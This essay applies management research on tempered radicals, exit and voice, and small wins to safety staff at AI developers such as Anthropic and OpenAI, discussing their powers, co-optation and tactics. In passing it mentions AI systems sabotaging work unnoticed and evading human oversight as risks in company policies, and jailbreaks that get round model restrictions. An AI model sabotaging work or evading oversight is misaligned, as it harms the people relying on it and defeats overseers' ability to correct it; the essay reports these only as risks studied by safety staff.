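# Tempered radicals and internal change agents as models for AI safety staff

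## What tempered radicals are and what AI safety staff do

A tempered radical is an employee committed both to an organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. If they speak too loudly, they lose the standing that made colleagues listen to them, but if they stay quiet, they change nothing. Management researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s, at first mainly among women and members of minorities in large organisations and later among environmental managers. People who work on safety at the companies building the most capable AI systems face at least roughly the same problem, and some of them think the technology could cause human extinction.

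*Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) named these employees tempered radicals, drawing on interviews, conversations, archival reports and personal reflections. It defines their cause as "fundamentally different from, and possibly at odds with" the dominant culture, so they need not be in open conflict with it. "Internal change agent" is a wider term for anyone who tries to change an organisation while employed there, whether or not change is part of their job. It includes a diversity officer or safety lead hired to make changes.

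Co-optation happens when an organisation absorbs its critics in a way that weakens their challenge to it. A company might give its sharpest internal critic a title, a budget and a seat at the meeting, and a year later the critic raises only the objections likely to succeed. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether she has been co-opted or is choosing her objections wisely.

Whether safety staff are tempered radicals depends on what one takes the company's culture to be. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worry about catastrophe is close to official doctrine. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An Anthropic researcher who fears extinction is therefore not at odds with her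 colleagues over that fear, but she may disagree with them about how fast to build, how much evidence of safety to demand first, and whether to hold back if rivals do not. Someone who builds misuse filters that the sales team also wants may not be a radical at all. Tempered radicalism is a stance held by only some safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI developer's models could do.

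### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the general form of the choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He started with firms whose product is getting worse. Some customers buy elsewhere and others complain, and managers can learn from either that something is wrong. He then extended the idea to parties, states and other membership organizations. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as "the attempt to improve it through communication"; a person can use both.

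For a customer, exit is usually easy, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. An employee who leaves may lose her salary, her colleagues and, at an AI company, access to models that outsiders cannot study as closely.

Hirschman argued that the threat of exit makes voice, or complaining from within, more effective. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, and she need not mention leaving as long as they know she could. But easy exit also weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most persistently.

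In his account, loyalty delays exit. A loyal member stays after a more detached person would have left, because she expects that she or someone else will fix the problems. The delay gives voice time to work. Unlimited loyalty undermines voice, however, because an employee whom nobody can imagine leaving cannot credibly threaten to leave. A tempered radical's influence therefore depends partly on the possibility that she will leave, even though she would rather stay. The threat is stronger if she is hard to replace. A company loses revenue whenever a customer leaves, but a researcher's departure hurts it only if her successor is worse or slow to find, or if the departure makes news.

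Hirschman's account of public evils applies uncomfortably well to AI developers. These are harms that people cannot escape by leaving the organisation that causes them. An official who resigns from a government, for example, still lives with its wars. Hirschman noticed that with such harms, the case for staying grows stronger as the organisation gets worse, because staying might prevent something worse still. His example was the officials under President Johnson who opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. Some of them became licensed doubters, whose colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. They were co-opted without changing their minds. The argument for staying may be correct in a given case, but it provides no criterion for when to leave.

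### Safety staff and their powers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Job titles differ between companies and roles overlap, but their safety work falls into five main kinds.

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended and how to detect when it does not. Evaluations staff measure what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Both groups usually have wide discretion over their methods and what they report as findings, but they only advise on whether a finding should delay a model.

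Safeguards staff work closest to the product. Anthropic (2026) lists among its planned defences classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse, and rapid fixes for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The people who build these systems decide many details of what users can get from a model. They are less free to decide how many harmless requests the company will tolerate blocking, because blocking them drives customers away.

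Preparedness is OpenAI's word for tracking catastrophic risks and judging how ready the company is for them. Policy staff deal with legislators and regulators and write the frameworks that govern all this work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European law. Policy staff can shape all of a rule's wording, but executives and boards decide whether to adopt it.

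Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets out who assesses risks and who decides how to respond. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues check it for gaps. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models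 already pose.

One safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, has real authority, which includes reviewing major contracts and overseeing the resources needed to carry out the policy. The experts who carry out the assessments have the right to voice concerns instead. Under the policy, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and are expected to object if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to more than one recipient. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

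These rights matter more than they did under the first version of the policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic then committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. An evaluator whose test showed that a model had reached that level could trigger an obligation. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published goals and reasoned reports. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit unilaterally to its own industry-wide safety recommendations, though it remains free to pause and promises to delay as needed if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model. A worrying test result is now less likely to trigger action automatically, so it matters more that someone can argue persuasively for action.

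OpenAI's arrangements show how vulnerable a safety team can be. Under its first framework, the Preparedness team evaluated models, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's work, and the board sat above both, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members to one-year terms. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A team with its own leader and name can press a case in a way that specialists spread across other groups may not. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation board governs safety practices across the company.

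Documents like these record only formal powers. An evaluator can have more or less influence than policy gives her, depending on whether the chief executive usually accepts her objections and whether anyone reads her drafts.

### The commercial setting

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), citing the company's filing, reported revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, after nearly 14-fold growth in twelve months. OpenAI is still private but has been preparing its own public offering.

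Anthropic's offering documents express the two commitments of a tempered radical in corporate form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing also warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage that *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close and rather sceptical reading, found that the filing still played down the danger. Mowshowitz also interpreted the core business plan as building AI that improves AI, and the filing as telling investors that the company will lose to its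 rivals if it does not achieve this.

Ownership gives the staff little direct control. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Employees get a special class of share that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, employees' votes can help the founders overrule the body meant to check them.

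Anthropic's stock-market listing could strengthen employees' threats to leave, since a well-known researcher's departure is now news for shareholders too. It could equally make managers warier of candid staff. By early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks, so there is no evidence for either effect.

### When a finding transfers

Almost none of the research on tempered radicals is about AI companies. Findings from banks, hospitals or manufacturers may still apply to AI companies, depending on how similar the settings are in five ways: how much time is available, how reversible the harm is, how visible the results are, how strong the business case for the change is, and how much outside pressure there is.

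Many of an insider's methods, such as building a reputation, finding allies and waiting for a sympathetic boss, can take years. But Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a model can be trained and replaced before a patient campaign is properly under way. Methods that work within a single round of testing may carry over well to AI safety work, but those that need a decade are of doubtful use, however well they have worked elsewhere.

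The consequences of a failed attempt at reform depend on whether the problem can still be fixed later. A company that promotes its staff unfairly does lasting harm to the people it passes over, but it can change the practice next year, and a reformer who fails at first can try again. Some AI problems can also be fixed, such as a filter that lets through dangerous requests, but others can't. One danger in Anthropic's policy is sabotage by AI systems that leaves "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". "AI risk" covers both kinds of problem, so the comparison has to be made harm by harm.

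Visible results let an insider prove a point and then ask for more. Anyone can count the women on a management committee or read the electricity bill, but a disaster that did not happen looks the same whether a safety team prevented it or it was never going to occur. According to the same policy, irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Results can also be visible only inside the company, as when 200 employees read a report that the public sees only with redactions. Persuading colleagues may still work then, but a method that depends on public credit will not.

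Insiders can make a business case for a change when it also makes or saves money. They are then asking the company to do something it already partly wants to do, so their success is weak evidence that insiders can win changes that go against its commercial interests. AI safety involves both kinds of request. Customers want models that follow instructions, and according to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more capable models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Holding back a finished model for three months, however, is a request of the second kind. Anthropic concedes that some of its safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

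Outside pressure comes from laws, regulators, campaigners, customers and the press, and it gives an insider something to point to besides her own opinion. It has grown quickly in AI. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and traces parts of Californian, New York and European regulation to those frameworks. But this pressure has gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so an employee who wants to keep one of those practices cannot tell her managers that the law requires it.

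## Theory: how insiders push for change and what pulls them into line

An employee who cannot cite a law in support of a change has to rely on her standing with colleagues. Meyerson and Scully's theory is about how she keeps that standing without giving up on the change.

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully drew the idea of the tempered radical partly from their own lives. As graduate students in the 1980s, they noticed that some academics felt at odds with their institutions, and they wanted to know how these people held on to their values without wrecking their careers. Meyerson later recalled that she and Scully had felt "completely alien in the business school". A theory with these origins is likely to describe the strain well, but it is weaker evidence about which methods succeed.

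### Ambivalence as strain and resource

Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, points out three meanings of "tempered": tempered radicals are moderate, experience has hardened them like steel, and they have a temper. They live with lasting ambivalence, a word that Meyerson and Scully trace to the Latin for "both" and "to be strong". Someone who became only mildly loyal and mildly rebellious would feel less torn but would no longer be ambivalent in this sense.

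Meyerson and Scully argue that tempered radicals are sincerely committed to both their organization and their cause. Managers often wonder whether the loyalty is an act, though, and activists wonder the same about the activism. This suspicion isolates tempered radicals, and many grow lonelier as they rise.

The same position also has advantages, because an "outsider within" knows how her organisation makes decisions and still notices things her colleagues have stopped noticing. A safety researcher might not learn whose doubts can delay a launch if she had only ever distrusted her company, or if she trusted it so completely that she saw no reason to find out.

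*Ambivalence in Organizations* (Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on mixed feelings at work in general. Some studies link ambivalence to creativity, better decisions by chief executives, and more accurate judgement among people who stay open to alternatives. Others link it to resistance to change, escapism among service staff, and a propensity for corporate crime. Ambivalence could plausibly help a safety researcher judge an unclear test result, but it could also make her worse at her job.

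### How insiders drift

Ambivalence is uncomfortable, and people look for ways to end it. *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing from the Center for Gender in Organizations at Simmons, describes two ways, which are to leave the organisation or to assimilate. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish four responses: avoidance (keeping the conflict out of mind), domination (letting one side win), compromise (giving each side part of what it wants) and holism (accepting both in full). They call a response effective if it makes the ambivalence less intense. By that measure, a researcher who stops worrying about catastrophe because the last six launches went well has coped effectively. For a tempered radical this is a failure, and it is hard for her to notice because it feels like relief.

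Drift can begin with a sensible decision to wait. *Tempered Radicalism Revisited* (Bell, Meyerson and colleagues, 2001) sets out the dilemma. People who act on their commitments early may never rise high enough to change much, while people who wait may "sell out" on the way up. The Simmons briefing describes a woman who wondered whether to lobby for on-site childcare now or after her next promotion, and feared the consequences of both. Glessmer, who works in university teaching, made such a choice while writing about the theory. She cut a long paragraph on her own experience to protect the insider status she had worked for.

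Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to push for change now or wait. To use invented numbers, she expects to have three times as much influence in five years, but each year she has a 15% chance of losing the will to use it. Her chance of still having the will after five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so waiting is worth 3 × 0.44, or about 1.3 times as much as acting now. If there is only a 50% chance that the decision she cares about will still be open by then, the figure falls to about 0.67 and she should act now. Waiting is therefore riskier when she wants to influence the release of a particular AI model, which may happen long before the five years are up, than when she wants to influence promotions, which will still be decided then.

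Insiders also drift by learning to talk like their colleagues, which they have good reason to do. *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) advises people to express their aims in language that the powerful already accept. It describes an environmentalist at an automotive technology company who argues for green technology on long-term financial grounds. When Hewlett-Packard cancelled all conferences to save money, Barbara Waugh, a manager there, relabelled her planned sustainability conference a "customer visit", and 150 people came.

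But the language can change the speaker. Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, spent a summer in the 1980s among American nuclear strategists, and an essay from IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict, revisits her account. Cohn arrived as a critic and found the strategists' jargon easy to criticize, but she then became fluent in it. The more she talked with them, the less nuclear war frightened her, because mastering the terms took up the attention she had meant to give to the war. A safety researcher who learns to discuss "residual risk" will probably get further in launch meetings, but may find it harder to say there that a lot of people could die. Meyerson and Scully's answer is for insiders to keep speaking their own language as well as the organization's, including to colleagues, which also helps them find others who understand it.

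Other concessions are smaller still. Colleagues test whether a newcomer fits in, for example by telling a sexist joke and seeing whether she laughs. The Simmons briefing argues that each time a woman passes such a test, she strengthens the norm that makes her working life difficult. As she becomes an insider, she may also become less likely to use her new privileges to change anything. Because each concession is small compared with the one before, she may never compare her current position with where she started.

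Bell and colleagues draw on Aída Hurtado's argument that white women are held in place by seduction and Black women by rejection. Many white women in corporations could hope for full membership if they behaved well. One manager in their data explained why she put up with discrimination: "I'd rather die before I cry." Black women felt more like house guests, sometimes uninvited ones, and had less to lose by speaking up. Safety staff at AI developers do not face anything like the racism in these accounts, but seduction describes their position quite well. Their employers recruit them, pay them and give them access to the most capable models, so they have a lot to lose by speaking up.

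### Keeping both commitments alive

Meyerson and Scully think people can sustain ambivalence for a long time. A tempered radical doesn't have to express both commitments in everything she does. She can go along with her colleagues in most meetings, as long as she also regularly acts on the other commitment. The Simmons briefing describes people who do this by seizing small local opportunities, making quiet changes and finding allies who also hide what they care about.

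Ties to people outside the organisation help an insider remember what she came to do. "You can't keep sane on your own," one of Meyerson's interviewees said. Bell and colleagues found the most durable ties among Black women whose families and childhood communities had taught them to help others advance. These ties did not depend on the women's employers. The women regarded pressing for change as an ordinary obligation and seldom talked about what they might gain or lose by it.

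That may be harder to arrange in AI safety. Confidentiality limits what a researcher can tell her friends, and if most of them work at other AI developers, they may have drifted in the same direction as she has. A former colleague at a university, or a relative outside the field, might be a better check.

Insiders can also test their objections on colleagues. Elsa Jackson, a marketing executive at a cosmetics company, disliked advertisements that showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She tried out her objection on trusted people in another department before taking it to the advertising group, which quickly withdrew several campaigns. Meyerson adds that small wins, meaning concrete results of moderate importance, may be the best protection against co-optation because they remind people what they stand for. All of this comes from interviews, and nobody in this research compared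 insiders who had such support with similar insiders who lacked it.

### Four tactics

In 2001 Meyerson turned the theory into advice for managers in a book, *Tempered Radicals*, and a Harvard Business Review article, *Radical Change, the Quiet Way*. The article sets out four tactics. The example of a hypothetical researcher who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities shows how they might carry over to AI safety work.

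Disruptive self-expression means acting in a way that feels right to the person and that others notice. John Ziwak, a manager at a fast-growing computer components company, started leaving work at six and generally refused calls in the early evening. His boss doubted his commitment at first, but colleagues adjusted and then began to copy him. Meyerson thinks such acts remind the people who do them of their own convictions and show everyone else an alternative. The imagined researcher could stop writing that a model "is safe" and write only that it passed certain tests on certain dates. She needs no permission for this, and the habit might spread, though it won't delay a launch by itself.

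In verbal jujitsu, a person turns an objectionable remark back on the speaker. When a colleague complained that gay people flaunt their lifestyle, Tom Novak, a gay executive, mentioned the large picture of the man's wife on his desk. If a product manager objects that the company cannot hold back a model over a speculative risk, a safety researcher might ask how speculative the revenue forecast is and suggest the same standard of evidence for both. The tactic works best against people who have already endorsed a principle, and AI developers have published many principles that a researcher could cite.

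Variable-term opportunism means using both sudden chances for change and ones a person creates over months or years. Chris Morgan, an investment manager, asked his company's cafeteria to wrap sandwiches only on request, and the staff went on to eliminate 12 other wasteful practices. Jane Adams worked more slowly at an extremely fast-growing, pre-IPO company, where she ran a 100-person software division under an autocratic chief executive. She avoided arguing with him about the culture, shared power with her own staff and let those who had done the work present it to executives. Within a year, several of her direct reports were managing in the same way.

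Adams's company resembles an AI developer more than Meyerson's other settings do, and a year is a useful timescale. But Adams had authority over the people whose behaviour she changed, while the imagined researcher has none over the people who set launch dates. The researcher might instead keep a costed plan for better monitoring ready and circulate it the morning after an incident, when managers are looking for a response to approve.

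Strategic alliance building means working with people who can add their power to one's own. At a professional services firm, four senior women found that part-time consultants kept failing evaluations that rewarded long hours. They went to executive men who regretted missing time with their families, and within months the firm had changed its evaluations. The researcher could approach the lawyers who check what her company tells investors, because they also want its claims to match the evidence.

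In her 2004 article, Meyerson says she thinks collective action works better than individuals acting alone when the target is large and specific, such as a significant shift in policy or resources. Postponing a model's release or reserving a share of computing power for safety work would be targets of this kind. A researcher could use the quieter tactics to improve how her company tests and describes its models, but she would probably need the support of many colleagues to change their release dates.

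### Thirty years at the bank

Meyerson describes a Black executive she calls Peter Grant, who held about 18 positions at a large West Coast bank. When he joined, he was one of a handful of people of colour on the professional staff. Hiring was one of his main responsibilities, and at each opportunity he tried to hire a highly qualified minority candidate. He asked every recruit to do the same and explained why it mattered.

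When minority employees wanted to quit over bias, Grant tried to talk them out of it. He told them, "If you leave, nothing here will change," which is Hirschman's case for loyalty. Some left anyway, and the bank lost their commitment to minority hiring. Grant endured racial slurs and waited longer than his peers for promotion. By the time he retired, after a 30-year career, more than 3,500 minority and female employees had joined the bank.

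His method relied on compounding, which starts slowly. If the number had grown at a steady rate from Grant alone to 3,500, it would have been about four after five years, 15 after ten and 230 after twenty. More than nine-tenths of the total would have arrived in the last decade. Real hiring would have been less smooth, but anyone who judged the effort after ten years might have called it a failure.

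It is unclear whether most of the 3,500 joined because of Grant or only a small fraction did. Meyerson doesn't report how many would have joined anyway, how many stayed, or what happened at similar banks. Grant's 30-year career ended by 2001, so it must have begun by 1971. Over those decades, anti-discrimination law and women's growing share of professional work would have raised the numbers at any large American bank.

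A safety researcher could copy him by hiring careful people and asking them to hire others. That would be worth doing if the most important decisions are decades away, but if they come within five years, she might have only three like-minded colleagues by then.

### How far to trust the cases

According to a sidebar in *HBR's 10 Must Reads on Change Management*, which reprints the article, Meyerson observed and interviewed dozens of tempered radicals and then did focused research with 236 people, from mid-level professionals to chief executives. Most worked at one of three publicly traded corporations. In 2004 she gave slightly different figures of 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who called themselves change agents.

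These interviews are good evidence of what tempered radicals do and how it feels, but poor evidence of how often it works. The definition of a tempered radical excludes anyone who has quit or lost interest in the cause, and the article's main examples also end well. Ziwak left work at six and kept his boss's respect, but for each manager like him, several others may have left at six and lost a promotion.

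Much of the evidence for the results comes from the people who were trying to achieve them, although Ziwak's boss did confirm that productivity had not suffered. Meyerson changed nearly all the names, so outsiders can't check the bank's records. She also didn't compare her cases with similar companies that had no tempered radical, or with similar employees who chose open confrontation.

Bell and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied the theory to the life stories of 100 Black and white women. At first the Black women seemed to press for change while the white women stayed mostly silent. The four researchers, two Black and two white, then argued about whether the white women might have been working for change quietly. In a conversation they reconstructed from memory, Scully worried that people who work invisibly look much like people who do nothing, and that praising invisible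 work might credit some women with courage they had not shown.

The study does provide a partial test, because people who are holding back on purpose should be able to explain what they are waiting for. Shawn White, one of the Black women in the study, could explain this, but the white women described no such strategy. The test is rather lenient, because an articulate person can invent a strategy afterwards. A safety researcher could make it stricter by writing down, before her next promotion, what she would object to and by when, and giving the note to a friend.

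### Who counts at an AI developer

Most of the people in Meyerson's examples pursued causes they weren't hired to pursue. *Ambiguity, Ambivalence, and Activism* suggests that the theory can also apply to people who, like safety staff, are paid to pursue their cause. The study draws on ten months of fieldwork with the data team in the mayor's office of a large city on the American West Coast. The team had an official mandate to make the city's data public, and some members considered themselves activists, or at least radical by the standards of civil servants.

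The mandate gave the team little direction on how to open the data or what would count as success. The vagueness of the team's role let its members expand it but also helped other departments resist them. Departments that did not want the extra work cited a lack of staff, technical problems or political complications. The team held informal meetings, drew on volunteers and experts outside the government, and sometimes gave up credit for its own work to win partners.

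An official mandate therefore did not settle how much other people would have to give up for the cause. Safety staff are likely to face the same problem. Executives can sincerely agree that testing for dangerous capabilities matters and still allow only three days for it, and both sides can cite a rule that requires "adequate" protections to support their position.

Organisations can also hold two official identities at once. Ashforth and colleagues cite a study of the Atlantic Symphony Orchestra, where a strike brought the ideal of artistic excellence into conflict with the need to make money. A musician who demanded excellence was defending something the orchestra already claimed to stand for. Safety researchers at Anthropic are in a similar position, since the company's stated purpose is responsible development. They can quote the company's own words to its managers, an advantage that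 Meyerson and Scully lacked as feminists in a business school. But because the company officially shares their cause, they may find it harder to tell when they have stopped pursuing it and are only repeating the company's position.

The definition still excludes some people, such as a researcher who thinks her company should not exist and joined only to slow it down. She lacks the commitment to the organisation that the theory requires. Executives are harder to classify. Seniority does not disqualify anyone, since Grant was a senior executive and Meyerson's sample included chief executives. A vice-president who argues with her peers for longer testing can be a tempered radical. A chief executive who says he shares the fear, but sets the pace himself because rivals will not slow down, is at odds mainly with his industry. To fit the definition, he would have to be at odds with his own company's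 culture, which he has more power over than anyone else.

Meyerson and Ella Bell disagreed about how broadly to apply the term "tempered radical". Meyerson wanted to include a manager who had put 30 percent of the women in her department on flexible schedules without official approval, though the manager had no radical aim and probably would not have called herself a change agent. Bell wanted to reserve the term for people fighting race or sex discrimination. Their colleague Stella Nkomo suggested a continuum. If the term is applied as broadly as Meyerson wanted, almost anyone who improves a safety test would qualify, and the theory would explain little about the particular difficulty of opposing one's own employer.

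A safety researcher is a tempered radical if she wants the company to succeed but would regularly choose differently from the people in charge when safety conflicts with the schedule. Whether she fits that description can change even if her views do not. A researcher who believed in Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its protections fell short agreed with company policy until February 2026. If she still thinks the company should bind itself that way, she now disagrees with it.

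## Theory: whether small wins suit sudden and irreversible risks

A researcher who wanted Anthropic to keep its 2023 commitment to pause has little chance of restoring it alone, but she might well get an extra week for a test or a clearer sentence in the next Risk Report. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick made the best-known case for pursuing goals of that size in *Small Wins* (1984). Most of his examples concern problems such as water pollution, alcoholism and sexist language, where people who fail can try again. But some of the harms safety staff worry about would be sudden and permanent, and might leave no chance to try again.

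### Why large problems make people think worse

Weick's argument begins with arousal, meaning how alert and tense someone is. Under the Yerkes-Dodson law, people perform better as arousal rises, up to a point, and then worse, and that point comes earlier on difficult tasks. Very tense people notice less, return to their earliest habits, lose their newest skills, and mistake new situations for old ones.

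Weick thought that describing a problem as enormous, as campaigners often do to get people to act, could backfire. Few people know how to end hunger or crime, and alarm makes them less likely to work it out. He therefore recommended redefining a large problem as a series of small ones that people can see how to solve. For example, they might get one city to discipline its local polluters instead of trying to end water pollution.

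Hope can add to stress. Weick drew on research suggesting that people feel most stress when a task is about as hard as they can manage, because they can't tell whether they will succeed. A researcher who thinks she can do nothing about extinction may be fairly calm. If a colleague persuades her that she might make a difference, she becomes more willing to act but also more tense, and so less able to think of a good plan. Aiming for a small win avoids this because the task is clearly within her abilities and she loses little if she fails.

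Weick based this argument on laboratory findings and case histories, and did not test it on people working on social problems. He acknowledged that the evidence on narrowed attention was mixed. He also wondered whether he needed arousal to explain why people fail to solve large problems, since someone might simply conclude that she can't cure cancer and decide to make dying patients more comfortable. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't save the patients. If everyone chooses a manageable part of a problem, there may be nobody working on the hardest part.

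Bardwell (1991), in *Problem-Framing*, applied similar ideas to environmental problems, including ones with irreversible consequences. She agreed that overwhelming descriptions make people feel helpless, but her remedy was to redefine the problem, which need not mean making it smaller. In a Colorado dispute over a proposed dam, some parties refused to discuss how to build it until they had settled whether anyone needed it. Asking instead how the area could meet its future water needs gave everyone something to work on and led to a long-term plan for the area. Bardwell also cites research in which the better problem-solvers spent more time defining the problem and proposed fewer, more abstract solutions, while the weaker ones mostly listed causes and solutions. A long list of small fixes may therefore be a sign that someone has not yet understood the problem.

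Alarm helps people who have already decided what to do and practised it thoroughly. An AI developer that has rehearsed shutting down a misbehaving model can reasonably treat the first warning as an emergency, while one without a plan needs calm people to write it. Weick's rule of thumb was that people who can tolerate high arousal should try for big wins, and everyone else for small ones. This is reasonable advice about temperament, but it doesn't help anyone decide which problems need a big win.

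### How one win leads to another

Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". A new test that evaluators run on every model qualifies, but a promise to improve testing does not. One win makes the next easier, because new allies bring their own solutions, opponents change their habits, and people who have succeeded get resources more easily. Opponents may also not resist a small win, since they tend to assume that big effects need big causes.

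People who try for a small win learn where the obstacles are. Feminists who campaigned against sexist language in the 1970s and early 1980s found that usage was easier to change, and their opponents more scattered and less formidable, than they had expected. The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment needed far more coordination and failed, though its success would have changed the American constitution, which the changes in usage did not do.

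Weick's example closest to catastrophe prevention is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. His mandate was to clean up the whole environment, but he started with water pollution and left air pollution, the most visible problem, for later. He found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him take action against cities, and on the agency's first day he announced five lawsuits against major cities. The early progress helped the agency achieve a long series of successes. However, a lawsuit against a major city is a small win only by the standards of a federal agency, and no safety researcher has comparable powers.

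To explain why small wins last, Weick borrowed a fable about counting paper. Someone has to count a thousand sheets, and she loses count whenever anyone interrupts her. If she counts in a single run, an interruption could make her recount as many as 999 sheets. If she puts the sheets into stacks of 100, she has to recount at most 108 items (nine stacks and 99 loose sheets). If she also makes stacks of ten within each hundred, she has to recount at most 27 items (nine stacks of 100, nine stacks of ten and nine loose sheets).

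She is also much more likely to finish. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each sheet, she has a 37% chance of counting 100 sheets without one, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of counting all thousand.

The fable assumes that the finished stacks survive every interruption. If the wind scatters them, she could again lose up to 999 sheets of work. Small wins can unravel at an AI developer, although Weick wrote that they "cannot unravel". Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team that August. Many of a safety team's wins also depend on the same few executives, so a single reorganisation could undo several at once.

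### Rayon and football

The best numbers in Weick's article come from a 1965 study by the economist Samuel Hollander of five DuPont plants that made rayon yarn. At the Old Hickory plant, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Changes in technique accounted for about three-quarters of the savings, and most of these changes were minor, such as introducing forklift trucks. The share due to minor changes was 83%, 80%, 79% and 100% at four of the plants. At the fifth, a new plant making a new product, it was only 46%.

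The minor improvements came from people who knew the operations well, which is encouraging for safety staff. But these improvements had almost stopped 10 to 15 years after a major change. Weick noted the possibility that minor improvements depend on an earlier major one and eventually run out, and left it for further research. If this holds for AI safety, staff could improve today's filters and tests for some time but would eventually need a method that nobody has yet invented. AI developers also resemble the fifth plant more than the other four, since their product keeps changing. DuPont's engineers could tell whether a change had worked from the cost of a pound of yarn, but safety staff have no such direct measure of the probability of a catastrophe.

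Weick also cited the record of the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team that had won 88 games and lost 27 under its coach by February 1980. They won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records, but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning records. Weick concluded that they became great by reliably winning the easy games. Winning the easy games works over a season in which most games count the same. If everything depended on a single game against a strong opponent, their record suggests they would have had about a 53% chance of winning, and the 59 easy wins would not have raised it much.

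Each small win changes the situation in which people attempt the next one, so they have to take opportunities as they come. Weick therefore did not expect small wins to lead step by step to a chosen goal. The wins may share only a general direction, and people often see a plan in them only afterwards.

### Muddling through and its critics

Weick built on the work of the political economist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Lindblom imagines an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, then rate every possible policy against them. No real administrator has the time or knowledge for this. Lindblom thought administrators do better to compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, choose one, see what goes wrong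 and adjust. This approach became known as incrementalism.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that incrementalism no longer exists as a distinct approach to policy-making, but that its components are flourishing in fields such as computer science. One component is local search, or looking for improvements close to the current position. Its well-known weakness is that it can stop at an option that is better than everything nearby but worse than a distant alternative. A safety team could likewise perfect the tests that executives see before a launch without addressing the larger problem, which is that the executives can ignore them.

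In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, the political scientist Lustick (1980) set out four conditions that make muddling through less useful and argued that they were implicit in its own logic. He used them to help explain why relatively centralised and planned organisations develop in some complex settings.

Morone and Woodhouse, two of Lindblom's former assistants at Yale, argue in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of dangerous technologies, that ordinary trial and error requires mistakes with bearable effects and clear information about them fairly soon. Environmental policy often lacks both. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover, and persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate. A budget set slightly too low does far less damage, and officials can correct it the following year.

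Climate researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) describe climate change as a problem in which time is running out, the people causing the harm are also trying to end it, no central authority is strong enough, and governments put off costs even when they know delay is dangerous. All four features fit frontier AI fairly well. They contrast climate policy with universal health care in the United States, which failed in 1993 and came back under President Obama, whereas people who lose on climate policy may find it is too late when they return.

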